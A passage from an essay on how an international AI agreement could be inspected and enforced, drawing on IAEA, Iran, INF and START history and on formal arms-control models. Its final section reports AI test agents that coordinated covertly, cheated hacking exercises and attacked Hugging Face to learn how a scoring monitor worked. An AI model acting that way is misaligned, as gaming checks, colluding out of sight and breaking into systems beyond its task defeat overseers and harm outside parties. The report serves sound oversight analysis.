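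Nearly all countries without nuclear weapons have a comprehensive safeguards agreement with the agency. Each government reports all its nuclear material and the design of every plant. Inspectors then measure and sample the material, compare it with the accounts, and install seals and cameras. The agency carries out about 3,000 verification activities a year at more than 1,300 facilities, according to Andersson Sundén and colleagues.

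These agreements work best for material that a government has declared. After failing to discover Iraq's secret nuclear programme before 1991, the agency drew up an Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors more information and lets them visit other places at short notice. The protocol is voluntary. Another rule, modified Code 3.1, requires a government to submit the design of a new plant as soon as it decides to build it. Under the older version, the design was due only 180 days before nuclear material arrived. An AI agreement would benefit from a similar rule, because inspectors could then ask for meters and network taps before builders finish a data centre.

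None of these rules lets inspectors switch off a reactor or seize uranium. Even after the board reports a breach, a government can keep a plant running until another state or the Security Council makes it stop.

The IAEA's powers are weakest over the countries that matter most for AI. The Non-Proliferation Treaty allows the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France to have nuclear weapons, and these countries choose which of their civilian plants to open to inspectors. Inspectors have no access to their weapons programmes. An AI agency on the same terms could inspect Brazil thoroughly, but in the United States and China it would see only what those governments chose to show it.

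### South Africa: disposal before inspection

South Africa secretly built six nuclear bombs in the 1970s and 1980s. President F. W. de Klerk ended the programme after he took office in 1989, and technicians took the bombs apart, melted down the uranium and destroyed the design documents. South Africa joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in July 1991. De Klerk did not publicly disclose the bombs until March 1993, so no inspector had watched the dismantling.

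This is almost exactly what Iraq did with its hidden weapons in 1991, and it could have led to the same years of suspicion. Instead, the IAEA soon reported that it had no reason to doubt South Africa's account. The main difference was that South Africa had kept the daily operating logs of its enrichment plant, which inspectors used to calculate how much bomb-grade uranium the plant should have produced. The result matched the government's stock, within the limits of measurement.

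South Africa also invited inspectors to go wherever they liked and talk to the people who had built the bombs. The inspectors watched workers fill two test shafts in the Kalahari Desert with concrete. The uranium stayed in South Africa under IAEA seals, and the government later refused American requests to give it up.

The agency could not have forced any of this. De Klerk wanted to end South Africa's isolation and had nothing to gain by hiding a bomb. A government that gave up a secret AI programme as willingly could probably convince inspectors that it had done so, even after crushing its chips, as long as it had kept the purchase records, electricity bills and logs of what the chips had done. Requiring operators to preserve these records would cost little.

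### Iran: what the 2015 agreement disposed of

In July 2015 Iran agreed with the United States, China, Russia, Britain, France and Germany to limit its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. A main worry was an unfinished reactor near Arak, which could have produced enough plutonium for one or two bombs a year. A clause quoted by emptywheel (2016) required Iran to remove the reactor's calandria, the vessel that would hold the fuel, and fill its openings with concrete, though the vessel would stay in Iran.

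On 16 January 2016 the agency confirmed in *Verification and Monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2016) that Iran had done this and had kept dozens of other promises. UN sanctions ended immediately (Rockwood, 2016). Iran therefore got something it badly wanted because inspectors certified its compliance, whereas Iraq was still under sanctions years after losing most of its weapons.

The agreement left different items in very different conditions:

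| Item | What Iran had done by January 2016 | What happened later |
|---|---|---|
| Arak reactor vessel | Filled the openings with concrete | Iran never finished the reactor |
| Surplus centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium | Put them in storage at Natanz under IAEA monitoring | Iran began reinstalling centrifuges in 2019 |
| Enriched uranium | Cut the stock to about 200 kg by dilution and by sending uranium abroad | Iran had about 9,875 kg by June 2025 |

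President Donald Trump took the United States out of the agreement in 2018 and restored American sanctions. Iran began to exceed the limits a year later. It could restart the stored centrifuges quickly because they still worked, much like AI chips in a data centre with its power off. The concrete in the reactor vessel caused a longer delay, though a shorter one than it seemed. In 2019 the head of Iran's atomic energy organisation said that Iran had secretly bought spare tubes for the vessel, which illustrates that inspectors can be certain a particular machine is useless without knowing whether its owner has another.

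### Iran: the attacks and the loss of access

For several years, the agency had asked Iran to explain traces of uranium at undeclared sites. On 12 June 2025, the agency's board found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement for failing to cooperate. Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites the next day, and the United States joined the attacks on 22 June. The agency withdrew its inspectors for their safety, and Iran passed a law suspending cooperation with the agency.

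In Cairo that September, Iran and the agency agreed on procedures for inspecting all declared sites, including the bombed ones. In November the board passed another resolution against Iran, which responded by ending the agreement, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*. The resolution may have been only a pretext, because the association also notes that Iran had taken no steps to carry out the agreement. However, Newsday reported in February 2026 that inspectors had visited every undamaged site at least once since the war, except a power plant still under construction.

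That month the agency saw in satellite images that vehicles were regularly driving up to tunnels at Isfahan where Iran had stored highly enriched uranium. It asked to inspect the tunnels, and Iran refused. The agency reported this to its board on 27 February, in *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2026). The United States and Israel attacked Iran again the next day.

By June 2026 the agency had access to one site, the Bushehr nuclear power plant. Three of Iran's 22 declared nuclear facilities are units at Bushehr. In *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), the agency said it could not establish how much enriched uranium Iran had, where it was or whether enrichment had stopped. It did not know the exact location of a new enrichment plant at Isfahan, which Iran said had also been attacked.

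The biggest worry is Iran's 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to up to 60%, a short step from the roughly 90% usually used in bombs. It contains about 265 kg of uranium-235, enough for ten bombs by the IAEA's measure of 25 kg each. Inspectors normally aim to check such material every month, but by late November 2026 they had not seen it for about 17 months. The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council* reports that the agency believes more than 200 kg is still at one site.

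The air strikes wrecked or badly damaged all three Iranian enrichment plants known to be operating, which is more physical damage than any inspector could have ordered. But they also ended the monitoring that tracked the uranium, which a few trucks can carry. Missiles could destroy a data centre just as thoroughly, but afterwards nobody would know who had copies of the AI models' weights.

#### Who is to blame for the deadlock

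Najafi (2026), Iran's ambassador to the agency, argues in *Iran Statement at the IAEA BoG on Iran Safeguards Agreement* that his country cannot carry out its obligations but has not suspended them. He cites the treaty-law rules on impossibility and fundamental change of circumstances, and points out that the agency itself left because Iran was too dangerous. He adds that the agency has never reported the diversion of "one gram" of nuclear material.

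*West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reported on 19 November that the United States, Britain, France and Germany had replied that there was no technical obstacle and that inspectors had long been ready to return. The agency says a safeguards agreement cannot be suspended under any circumstances. In June 2025 the board found that the agency could not verify that there had been no diversion of nuclear material. UNSCOM had the same dispute with Iraq over the burden of proof.

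Iran's legal argument is weaker for its undamaged sites, some of which it opened to inspectors in 2025. According to Asharq Al-Awsat, the agency's director-general, Rafael Grossi, said in November that Iran used to raise concerns about safety and contamination at the bombed sites but now wanted a wider political agreement first. Iran's deputy foreign minister said there would be no access until the war had ended permanently and Iran's conditions had been met. He suspected that the requests to see damaged sites were meant to measure how well American weapons had worked.

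That suspicion is self-serving but not absurd, given how American agencies used the inspections in Iraq. An inspector's report on a bombed site would help the attacker choose what to hit next. Iran can also point to the timing, since both wars began a day after the agency's board or its staff had criticised Iran, as Mint's *Iran Nuclear Impasse Deepens After US Wins UN Watchdog Vote* points out. The attacks must have taken much longer than a day to prepare, so the timing doesn't show that the agency helped to plan them. But any government would hesitate to admit inspectors if it thought their findings might lead to an attack.

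The MIRI drafts could create this problem by design, because they let states use force on credible evidence of a violation, and inspectors would produce much of that evidence. A country that expected an attack after a bad report might decide that refusing an inspection was safer than failing it.

### Who pays, votes and supplies the information

The United States pays about a quarter of the IAEA's regular budget and China roughly 15 to 20%, followed by Japan and Germany. The board approves the budget, and some work also depends on voluntary contributions. These covered €4.6 million of the €10.4 million annual cost of extended monitoring in Iran, according to the IAEA (2025). Donors had pledged enough to last until January 2026. In 1982, after other members rejected the Israeli delegation's credentials, the United States stopped taking part in the agency and withheld money for several months.

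The IAEA's board has 35 members. Each year the outgoing board chooses 13, mostly the countries with the most advanced nuclear technology. All member states elect the other 22 for two-year terms. The five recognised nuclear powers sit on the board every year in practice but have no veto. The resolution referring Iran to the Security Council passed 23 to 3, with 8 abstentions, although China and Russia voted against it.

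They still have Security Council vetoes. Ali Vaez of the International Crisis Group called the referral "an exercise in futility" in Khaleej Times' *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council over nuclear 'non-compliance'* (2026). The Security Council met on 27 October, and Grossi again asked Iran for access, according to Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026). Three weeks later, Bushehr was still the only site inspectors could enter.

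An AI agency with the same board could formally find that the United States or China had broken the rules, which is more than the November MIRI draft would allow. The finding would embarrass the country and might persuade others to impose sanctions, but it would not close a data centre.

#### Other people's intelligence

The agency has no spy satellites. It buys commercial images, reads published material and accepts information from governments, which have their own reasons for offering it. In 1992 its samples from North Korea did not match the government's account of how much plutonium the country had made. American satellite photographs then showed two sites where North Korea seemed to have hidden waste. When the agency demanded to see the sites, North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

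Some of the evidence against Iran also came from rival intelligence services. In 2018 Israeli agents stole part of Iran's nuclear archive from a warehouse in Tehran, and Israel shared the documents with the agency. Inspectors later found uranium traces at some of the places Israel had identified. The agency says it checks such material, and finding the traces is good evidence that it does, as is its earlier exposure of the forged Niger documents.

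Verifying tips does not correct a bias in which tips an inspectorate receives. Israel is outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty and has no comprehensive safeguards agreement, so nobody can use an archive stolen from Israel to demand an inspection of its weapons programme. Grossi rejects the charge of double standards, saying he can only apply the agreements each country has signed, and he is right about the law. An AI inspectorate would receive many tips from American intelligence about China, and probably many from Chinese intelligence about the United States, but far fewer about countries that no state with good satellites was worried about.

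#### Pressure on the director-general

The United States tried to stop Mohamed ElBaradei, the Egyptian lawyer who had led the IAEA since 1997, from winning a third term. He had contradicted American claims about Iraq, and American officials thought him too soft on Iran. In December 2004 the *Washington Post* reported that the United States had intercepted dozens of his calls with Iranian diplomats to find something to use against him. An agency spokesman replied that the IAEA had always assumed such monitoring took place. No other country supported the campaign, and the board reappointed ElBaradei in June 2005. He and the agency won the Nobel Peace Prize that October.

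His successor, Yukiya Amano of Japan, attracted the opposite suspicion. In a 2009 cable that WikiLeaks later published, American diplomats wrote that he had described himself as "solidly in the U.S. court" on key strategic decisions. Amano maintained publicly that his work was factual and impartial. The cable gives only the diplomats' impression of what a new director wanted them to hear, and is not evidence that he altered a finding.

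Iran makes similar accusations against Grossi. It suspended cooperation partly because the agency had not condemned the attacks on Iranian sites, according to Xinhua's *Iran slams IAEA board resolution referring nuclear issue to UN Security Council* (2026). On the day the bombing began, Grossi cited resolutions that say armed attacks on peaceful nuclear facilities violate the UN Charter, and said that such facilities must never be attacked. The statement did not condemn Israel or the United States. Grossi denies ignoring Iran's cooperation and says there has been little of it.

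José Bustani at the OPCW and Mohamed ElBaradei at the IAEA both annoyed the same US administration. Bustani lost his job, while ElBaradei, who had more support from European governments, kept his. Neither case suggests that rules alone can protect a director-general from removal.

### Watching each other: the INF Treaty and START

The United States and the Soviet Union inspected each other's missiles and never let an international agency do it. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, they gave up all ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 km, and each sent inspectors to watch the other destroy them. The Soviet Union eliminated 1,846 missiles and the United States 846 within three years. Crews burned the rocket motors, blew the missiles up or cut them to pieces. Before destroying a missile, each side could remove and keep its nuclear device and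 guidance system.

The treaty therefore eliminated the missiles but not their warheads. This ended an immediate danger, because a warhead needs something to carry it, but both sides could reuse the nuclear material in new weapons. An AI agreement that required chips to be destroyed but let developers keep their models would have a similar gap.

Each side could at first make twenty short-notice visits a year without needing anyone's vote. The inspection team named the site after landing, and the host had to take the team there within nine hours. But inspectors could go only to places on an agreed list. The Americans had wanted the right to inspect anywhere at any time, but lost enthusiasm when the Soviets seemed willing to accept it, because Soviet inspectors could then have asked to enter American intelligence sites and private arms factories.

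American inspectors, who lived for years at the missile factory at Votkinsk, had to tell a permitted missile from a banned one without learning everything about its design. AI inspectors would face a similar problem. The factory was still allowed to make a longer-range missile whose first stage looked very like that of the banned SS-20. To check which type was leaving, the Americans could measure large containers, X-ray part of each one on its way out and open a few each year. In early 1990 the two governments argued over the X-ray machine, and the Soviets sent several missiles out without letting the Americans scan them. They settled the dispute within weeks.

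The 1991 START treaty extended this system to long-range weapons. Both sides blew up missile silos, and the Americans cut up B-52 bombers and left the pieces in the Arizona desert for Russian satellites to photograph. START's successor, New START, allowed each country 18 inspections a year from 2011.

#### What ended mutual inspection

Inspections under the INF Treaty stopped in 2001, as planned, because all the banned missiles had been eliminated. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a new cruise missile with a banned range. Russia denied it and complained that American missile-defence launchers in Romania could fire cruise missiles. In January 2019 Russia displayed what it said was the missile's container, but American officials stayed away because looking at a container would not show how far the missile could fly. The United States left the treaty that August.

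Resident inspectors would probably not have caught the missile, because a different company made it in a different city. In 1987, the two sides had agreed to monitor the place where a violation then seemed most likely. An AI agreement that stationed engineers at today's largest data centres could become outdated in the same way, and much faster.

New START failed for political reasons. The United States and Russia suspended inspections in March 2020 because of the pandemic. Russia refused to resume them in 2022, saying that sanctions made it hard for its inspectors to travel. In February 2023 it suspended its participation in the treaty over American support for Ukraine. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026.

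Mutual inspection probably suits the United States and China better than the other two models. Neither would have to hand its data centres to an authority or trust a secretariat, and if one refused an inspection, the other could bar its inspectors in return. That threat works only while both sides value their own inspections. A government that thought it was a few months from a decisive lead in AI might willingly give up its visits to the other's data centres.

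The United States and China would also start with less experience. American and Soviet negotiators had spent nearly two decades limiting missiles before either side let inspectors into a factory, and China has never accepted American inspections of its nuclear forces. An agreement with China might begin with something narrower, such as having a few engineers check that a data centre both sides had agreed to close still had no power.

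Mutual inspection also leaves out third countries. When the United States left the INF Treaty, American officials cited China as well as Russia, because China had never joined and had built large numbers of missiles that the treaty would have banned. If the United States and China stopped training larger models, each would soon need to know what developers elsewhere were doing, and neither could learn that by inspecting the other.

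## What comparisons across treaties and formal models show

Andersson Sundén and colleagues compared 99 mechanisms for checking compliance in 33 treaties from 1959 to 2015. Only 4.9% of the mechanisms in treaties between two countries used inspectors from an international institution, compared with 47.4% in treaties with more members. Washington and Moscow followed the usual two-country pattern when they inspected each other's missiles without an international agency. Larger treaties probably use international inspectors more often because governments inspecting each other would have many more visits to arrange. Thirty governments, for example, make 435 pairs.

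If the percentages cover all 99 mechanisms, they must be 3 out of 61 and 18 out of 38. These counts are small, and one treaty can supply several mechanisms, so a few organisations such as the IAEA and the OPCW may account for most of the 18. More than half of the mechanisms in the larger treaties didn't use institutional inspectors. The analysis came out of a two-day research sprint in April 2026, attended by about 60 arms control professionals, researchers and students, and appeared as a blog post without statistical tests. It is a reasonable guide to what governments have usually agreed to, but not to how well those mechanisms worked.

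Institutions also use remote monitoring eight to nine times as often as states that inspect each other. The IAEA has cameras and seals at nuclear plants, and the nuclear test ban treaty's organisation has a worldwide monitoring system with 337 facilities. Andersson Sundén and colleagues conclude that an AI body should rely mainly on continuous monitoring, with visits as a backup. The engineering evidence also supports this, but the difference in how often remote monitoring is used may be due as much to what the institutions monitor as to the institutions themselves. Reactors stay in one place and nuclear explosions shake the ground far away, whereas a hidden cluster of a hundred AI chips gives off no comparable signal.

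### Inspections that nobody has to request

Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose a new AI organisation built around a Global AI Monitoring Network. The network would collect data on electricity grids, chip exports and cloud service use, and readings that operators volunteered. Inspectors would visit the largest facilities routinely, and other sites if the data looked unusual or a member requested it. Some anomalies would trigger a challenge inspection automatically, so that no government would have to accuse another.

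The automatic trigger is meant to fix a serious weakness of the chemical weapons treaty, under which no member has ever requested a challenge inspection. Andersson Sundén and colleagues argue that governments are especially unlikely to request one when a great power protects the suspect. For the smelter in Inner Mongolia, a rule might require an inspection of any unregistered site that drew more than ten megawatts steadily, day and night. Under that rule, the United States would not have to reveal what its satellites had seen, and China could not complain that a rival had singled it out.

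Someone, presumably the member governments, would still have to choose the threshold. A low one would send inspectors to cryptocurrency mines and refrigerated warehouses, while a high one would miss small clusters. Governments would still argue about whom to inspect, but they would have to do it by arguing about a general rule. Much of the data would come from the governments and companies under inspection. China could turn away inspectors sent by an automatic rule as easily as those sent by a council vote.

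### Why stricter inspection can prevent an agreement

Arms races are expensive for both sides, yet countries rarely agree to limit their weapons. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) explains this with a model of two countries. One could secretly arm. The other wants to know whether it is arming, and could respond by arming too, imposing sanctions or attacking. Both would be better off with a deal in which the first country does not arm and the second makes concessions.

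Inspection must meet two conditions for a deal to last. It must be likely enough to catch cheating, which Coe and Vaynman call the transparency requirement. It must also not reveal so much about the inspected country's defences that the other side would rather attack or arm than keep the deal, which they call the security requirement. No deal is possible if catching cheating takes more access than the security requirement allows.

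The minimum depends on how tempting it is to cheat. Leaving out the model's discount for future payoffs, a country keeps the deal if:

[p + t × (1 − p)] × S ≥ p × G − k

Here p is the chance that secret arming succeeds in a given period, and t is the chance that inspectors notice an attempt. S is what the deal saves the two countries, which is the most the inspecting country could offer as a reward. G is how much better off the cheat would be with its new weapons than if it were caught and punished, and k is the cost of arming. The bracketed term is the chance that the cheat loses its reward, either because it succeeds and everyone finds out or because inspectors catch it first.

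Suppose S is 20, G is 50 and arming costs nothing. If secret arming has a 10% chance of success in each period, inspectors need at least a 17% chance of noticing it. If the chance of success is 20%, they need at least a 38% chance. A data centre that could finish a banned training run in a couple of weeks would therefore need much closer inspection than a weapons programme that takes years.

The maximum depends on what else inspectors would see. Coe and Vaynman expect the danger to be greatest where the army owns the site, other secrets are kept there, or the government is generally secretive. They compare a ban on producing uranium and plutonium for weapons with a ban on turning that material into bombs. Inspectors could check the production ban at a few large, slow plants. To check the ban on making bombs, they would have to search many military bases for a small, quick activity that looks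 like testing ordinary explosives.

Coe and Vaynman tested the model against history. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections because it feared they would expose its military weaknesses, while France would not accept limits without inspections. The most successful agreement of the period covered large warships, which each country's spies could track. Most Cold War agreements also covered weapons that each side could monitor from outside.

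Their third case is Iraq, which they say obstructed UNSCOM because it feared the United States would use inspections to overthrow Saddam Hussein, not because it had something to hide. This explanation fits the late 1990s much better than the years before 1995, when Iraq was concealing its biological programme. The three arms races account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over the past two centuries, but they are only three cases, and other causes contributed to each.

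#### Access to a data centre

Applied to AI, the model suggests that each kind of access would have a different price:

| Access | What inspectors could establish | What else they might learn |
|---|---|---|
| Power meter for the building | Whether the chips are probably training a model together | How busy the site is |
| Probe on each chip | Whether that chip is training | Possibly something about the model's design |
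| Network fingerprints, with re-runs in a neutral data centre | Whether the operator described its work truthfully | Very little, if the system works as designed |
| Code, training data and checkpoints | How the developer made the model | Enough to copy it |

The neutral data centre that Harack and colleagues propose would give inspectors more certainty without revealing much more to them. It could therefore make a deal possible where ordinary inspections would not, which makes it one of the most valuable engineering projects in this field.

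Coe and Vaynman would expect inspection to be less risky for the United States, where data centres mostly belong to private companies and the press is free. China's government is more secretive, so it would probably have more to fear. But both countries would worry about their code and model weights, because someone who copied a model's weights would have the model itself, whereas a Soviet inspector who saw inside an American missile factory could not leave with a missile.

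The model also suggests that governments might accept a cap on the number of large data centres before they accept the research ban in the MIRI drafts. The cap would resemble the old limits on warships, because satellites can see the data centres' cooling equipment. The research ban would resemble the ban on making bombs from uranium, because both involve small, easily disguised work in many places.

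Coe and Vaynman assume in their model that inspectors sometimes miss cheating but never accuse an honest country, which is too optimistic for AI. The chip detectors tested so far give false alarms, and a country that expected sanctions after one would have less reason to sign.

### After inspectors find a violation

A government may cheat even if it expects inspectors to catch it. Fred Iklé argued in a 1960 RAND Corporation memorandum, *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements*, that the risk of detection deters a country only if it expects the consequences to outweigh the gains from cheating. He developed the point in a 1961 article, "After Detection—What?"

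In a simple inspection game, a country cheats if its gain is greater than the chance of detection times the chance that a penalty follows times the size of the penalty. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a country would gain 10 by cheating and lose 40 under sanctions. Suppose also that it keeps its gain even if caught, as it would if it had already trained the model.

| Country | Chance that sanctions follow | Expected cost if caught | Chance of detection needed to deter it |
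|---|---|---|---|
| Weak country | 100% | 40 | 25% |
| Country that can veto sanctions | 10% | 4 | Even 100% is not enough |
| The same country, if its rival also responds alone at a cost to it of 15 | 10% | 19 | 53% |

Inspectors can deter the weak country even if they miss most violations. They cannot deter the country with a veto, even with better sensors, because it gains 10 from a violation and expects to lose only 4 if caught. A weak country with a powerful protector is in much the same position, as Syria was while Russia shielded it in the Security Council. Detection matters again in the last row, where a rival can punish a violator without anyone's vote, for example by cutting off chip sales.

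The result also depends on what a government believes about the technology. If it thought superintelligence would give it permanent military dominance, the gain might be 1,000 instead of 10, and no likely sanction would deter the government. If it thought superintelligence would kill its own citizens, it would have nothing to gain and might need little inspection. The hardest case would be a government that believed the danger was real but thought its own engineers could handle it.

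#### Why a shutdown order is a weak deterrent

Iklé distinguished military responses that restore the balance from those that punish the violator. Roberts (2001), in *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"*, quotes Iklé's summary of how the first kind looks to a violator: "heads you lose, tails we're even". A country that faces nothing worse than a return to the starting point has little reason not to cheat.

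A shutdown order has the same weakness. If inspectors catch a banned training run and stop it, the country loses the run but is otherwise no worse off. If inspectors had an 80% chance of stopping the run and a successful run was worth 10, the attempt would still be worth 2 on average, minus the cost of the wasted computing. An AI body would therefore need a further penalty, such as taking some of the country's chips or banning it from buying new ones.

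Iklé thought injured countries should deter cheats by showing that they were ready to spend more on arms and risk a fiercer competition. But a government that believed superintelligence would probably kill everyone could hardly threaten to build it in revenge. This may help explain why the MIRI drafts rely on sanctions and military force instead.

He also doubted that sanctions would last, because the injured country might care more about other policies. Roberts found that by 2001 governments had many more ways to respond. The American negotiator Robert Gallucci credited sanctions with helping to persuade North Korea to make concessions over its nuclear programme. But Middle Eastern countries took little interest in North Korea's violations, and East Asian countries took little in Iraq's. An unapproved medium-sized training run in China might similarly worry few countries besides the United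 States.

Even the injured country may prefer to say nothing. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American research institute, argues in a critique of arms control that Washington usually avoids acting on violations because it wants to protect the arms control process. The INF Treaty partly supports this view, since the United States stayed in it for five years after publicly accusing Russia of a violation, but it eventually left. Carnegie and Carson, in *The Spotlight's Harsh Glare*, suggest a better reason for silence. Publicity shows other countries how common cheating is and makes the cheat seem more threatening, and both effects can weaken the rules. An inspectorate that had to publish every breach could avoid accusations of favouritism, but it might encourage other countries to cheat.

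### Formal and actual independence

An agency's legal independence is a poor guide to how freely it works. In *Beyond Institutional Design* (2017), Lall studied 53 international organisations to test whether those with more freedom from governments performed better. He measured performance using British, Australian, Dutch, Swedish and Danish government ratings of whether the organisations met their goals, spent money well and listened to the people they served.

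Lall scored each organisation's actual autonomy out of six. The score was higher if staff proposed policies, drafted the budget and prepared the agenda, if members decided by majority vote, and if more money came from sources other than governments. He took the data on staff and voting from a survey of the organisations' heads, and the data on funding from the organisations' financial accounts. He then scored each organisation's formal autonomy in the same way, using its founding documents and rules.

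The scores for formal and actual autonomy had a correlation of only 0.35. An organisation with one more point of actual autonomy scored about 0.11 higher on a performance scale from 0 to 1. For formal autonomy, the difference was about 0.02, too small to distinguish from no effect. Actual autonomy was also clearly linked to performance in four of the five governments' ratings, all except Denmark's, which covered just 17 organisations.

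Lall illustrates the difference with two UN food agencies in Rome. The constitution of the Food and Agriculture Organization has its director-general propose policy and allows most decisions by majority vote. In practice, committees of government delegates write the main proposals, and members almost always decide by consensus. At the World Food Programme, officials do set the agenda. During the Cold War they pushed through projects in Cuba and Vietnam despite opposition from the United States, the programme's largest donor. The World Food Programme had one of the best performance ratings in the study, and the Food and Agriculture Organization had one of the worst.

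This is useful evidence that independence can help an organisation do its job, but it may not apply well to inspectors. More than three-quarters of the 53 organisations worked in fields such as aid, health, education and the environment. A government loses little if a food project it dislikes in Cuba goes ahead, but it may see an unwelcome inspection of its army's data centre as a threat to its security. Governments may also give more freedom to organisations that already perform well. Lall tested for this and still found that autonomy helped, although he advises caution about the test.

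By Lall's measures, the technical body in the November treaty draft would have little autonomy even under its formal rules, because two governments would hold vetoes and supply its regular budget. The September draft's voting rules would allow more autonomy, but its members could still end up deciding everything by consensus, as members of the Food and Agriculture Organization did.

### What an inspectorate needs from governments

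Financial dependence is probably the easiest kind to reduce. Iraqi oil revenue, rather than contributions from governments, funded UNMOVIC. An AI body could charge owners for registering their chips. A yearly fee of $10 on each of the 20.2 million frontier AI chips that Epoch AI counted would raise about $200 million a year. Governments would still have to make companies pay, but no single country could cut off the whole budget.

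**Staff** would be harder to secure. A senior AI engineer earns about 4 to 37 times as much as an IAEA or OPCW inspector, according to pay figures that Andersson Sundén and colleagues give without a source. A hundred AI engineers, roughly the number of inspectors at the OPCW, would cost $50 million to $300 million a year, compared with $8 million to $13 million at current inspectors' pay. Governments could afford this, but might struggle to justify paying an inspector more than the head of the agency.

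Technicians could count chips and check seals, but the body would also need some experts who could tell whether a developer's explanation made sense. Experts borrowed from AI companies might be lenient toward a future employer. The body would also have to retain its experts. Andersson Sundén and colleagues say the OPCW already loses expertise because it limits staff to seven years.

The pay gap affects independence as well as competence. Lall found that organisations doing highly technical work had more autonomy in practice, and argues that governments find it harder to interfere in work they do not understand. In AI, the companies and the leading governments might understand the work better than the inspectors do.

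A government that uses intelligence to expose another country's violation may also reveal how it found out. *Secrets in Global Governance*, by Carnegie and Carson, calls this a disclosure dilemma. In 1978, the United States had clear signs that Pakistan had misled it about a secret nuclear weapons programme, but kept them private. An American assessment after the Cuban missile crisis concluded that publicity about the crisis had damaged US intelligence collection.

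Intelligence is easier to share with an agency that can keep it secret. Using data on intelligence disclosures to the IAEA, Carnegie and Carson (2020), in *Nuclear Proliferation*, found that better protection of secrets led to more sharing and fewer suspected nuclear facilities. The second result needs some caution, because many things besides intelligence affect how many facilities look suspicious. Acton (2014), in *International Verification and Intelligence*, considers sharing essential to verification, despite the risks to the intelligence services and the agency.

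The November draft would discourage governments from sharing intelligence, because its technical body could not withhold information from either government. China would see any American tip about a hidden cluster on Chinese territory. Better secrecy would solve that problem, but governments would still choose which violations to reveal, a problem that Carnegie and Carson identify.

Access always depends on the inspected state, even at peaceful nuclear plants. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (2013) described an IAEA report of several states delaying inspectors, restricting their activities or refusing to let them take environmental samples. More money or better staff would not have prevented this. An AI agreement could treat a refusal as a violation in itself, but this would help only if someone was willing to act on the violation.

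**Enforcement** is the hardest part to make independent. The body could make consequences more automatic by having chipmakers stop deliveries to any country that refused an inspection, but the governments of the countries where they operate would have to let them comply.

### Whether powerful backers help or harm

Lall's later work supports the view that powerful states damage the bodies they control. In the University of Oxford's *Dr Ranjit Lall's book proposes new theory*, he says that institutions can be effective only if powerful members are prevented from "capturing" them. José Bustani's removal from the OPCW is one example. American spying through UNSCOM is another, because it gave Iraq a stronger argument for keeping inspectors out.

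An inspectorate that no powerful state supports may never gain access to the sites it is supposed to inspect. The League of Nations had the right to continue inspecting Germany after 1927 and never used it. UNMOVIC got into Iraq only when the United States threatened to invade. Roberts observes that international arms control depends heavily on a few interested states to push others into acting, and worries that the United States is often not one of them.

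The two views conflict less if we separate inspectors' findings from the pressure that gets inspectors access. Hans Blix had strong American pressure behind his inspections, yet he refused to endorse American claims about Iraq's weapons. UNMOVIC's rules on staff and intelligence made it easier for him to refuse. Dependence on states is also less dangerous when it is spread among states that disagree. Mohamed ElBaradei kept his job at the IAEA because other governments would not join the American campaign to remove him.

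No backer could force the United States or China to accept an inspection. If either refused, the body would have to rely on the other to respond. It could keep its findings honest, but its access would last only as long as both governments cared more about seeing each other's data centres than about hiding their own.

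## What oversight of AI developers showed in 2025 and 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. (An agent is an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks by itself.) OpenAI then let three outsiders investigate: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, and Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. Their findings describe the attack and also show how much outside investigators depend on the company they are investigating.

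### The attack on Hugging Face

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, traced the attack to a set of hacking exercises called ExploitGym. In each exercise, an agent has to break into a program through a specific flaw and retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag, as proof. The exercises' designers estimate that 30 to 40% of them can't be solved through the specified flaw.

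OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on these exercises and meant to keep them apart, but they all downloaded software from the same internal store. Some agents with impossible exercises noticed traces of others there and began leaving messages by creating folders with long names. Roughly 1,200 agents eventually exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that the agents found a way to calculate the flag for any exercise within four hours. However, they believed that a scoring program would read the records of their work and disqualify any agent that had cheated. About 700 of them attacked Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the scoring program worked. As far as the investigators could tell, OpenAI had never put that check in place.

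### What OpenAI let the investigators see

On 29 July, OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions, such as which models had taken part and whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. OpenAI chose the period the investigators could examine, from 26 June to 13 July. The investigators planned to spend two days at OpenAI's offices but had six, because OpenAI invited them back twice. They received the agents' messages and about 1,300 transcripts of their work, including unedited reasoning, and spoke to nine OpenAI researchers.

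This was generous access by the standards of the industry, but it had large gaps. An unreleased research model was behind about 95% of the agents, and the investigators could not run it. They also had no direct access to OpenAI's computer systems and had to ask for whatever data they wanted. Their agreement excluded the following:

- how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, and whether its planned fixes would work
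- how the models had come to behave this way during training
- whether the attack was part of a wider pattern
- what the agents did after 13 July, when they broke further into OpenAI's own systems

METR had wanted an investigation to cover several of these. According to The Decoder, it called for researchers to find out whether particular training runs had encouraged the misbehaviour and whether the developer's remedies would deal with the cause. METR accepted that this could take weeks or months.

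OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the published findings. It allowed only thirty direct quotations of the agents' reasoning and cut some of the explanation of how the main model was trained. The investigators kept the right to say whether the cuts mattered, and they reported that OpenAI had removed nothing else important to their conclusions. That right protects readers from being misled about the questions the investigators answered, but it doesn't address the questions they were not allowed to ask.

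### How much they could check for themselves

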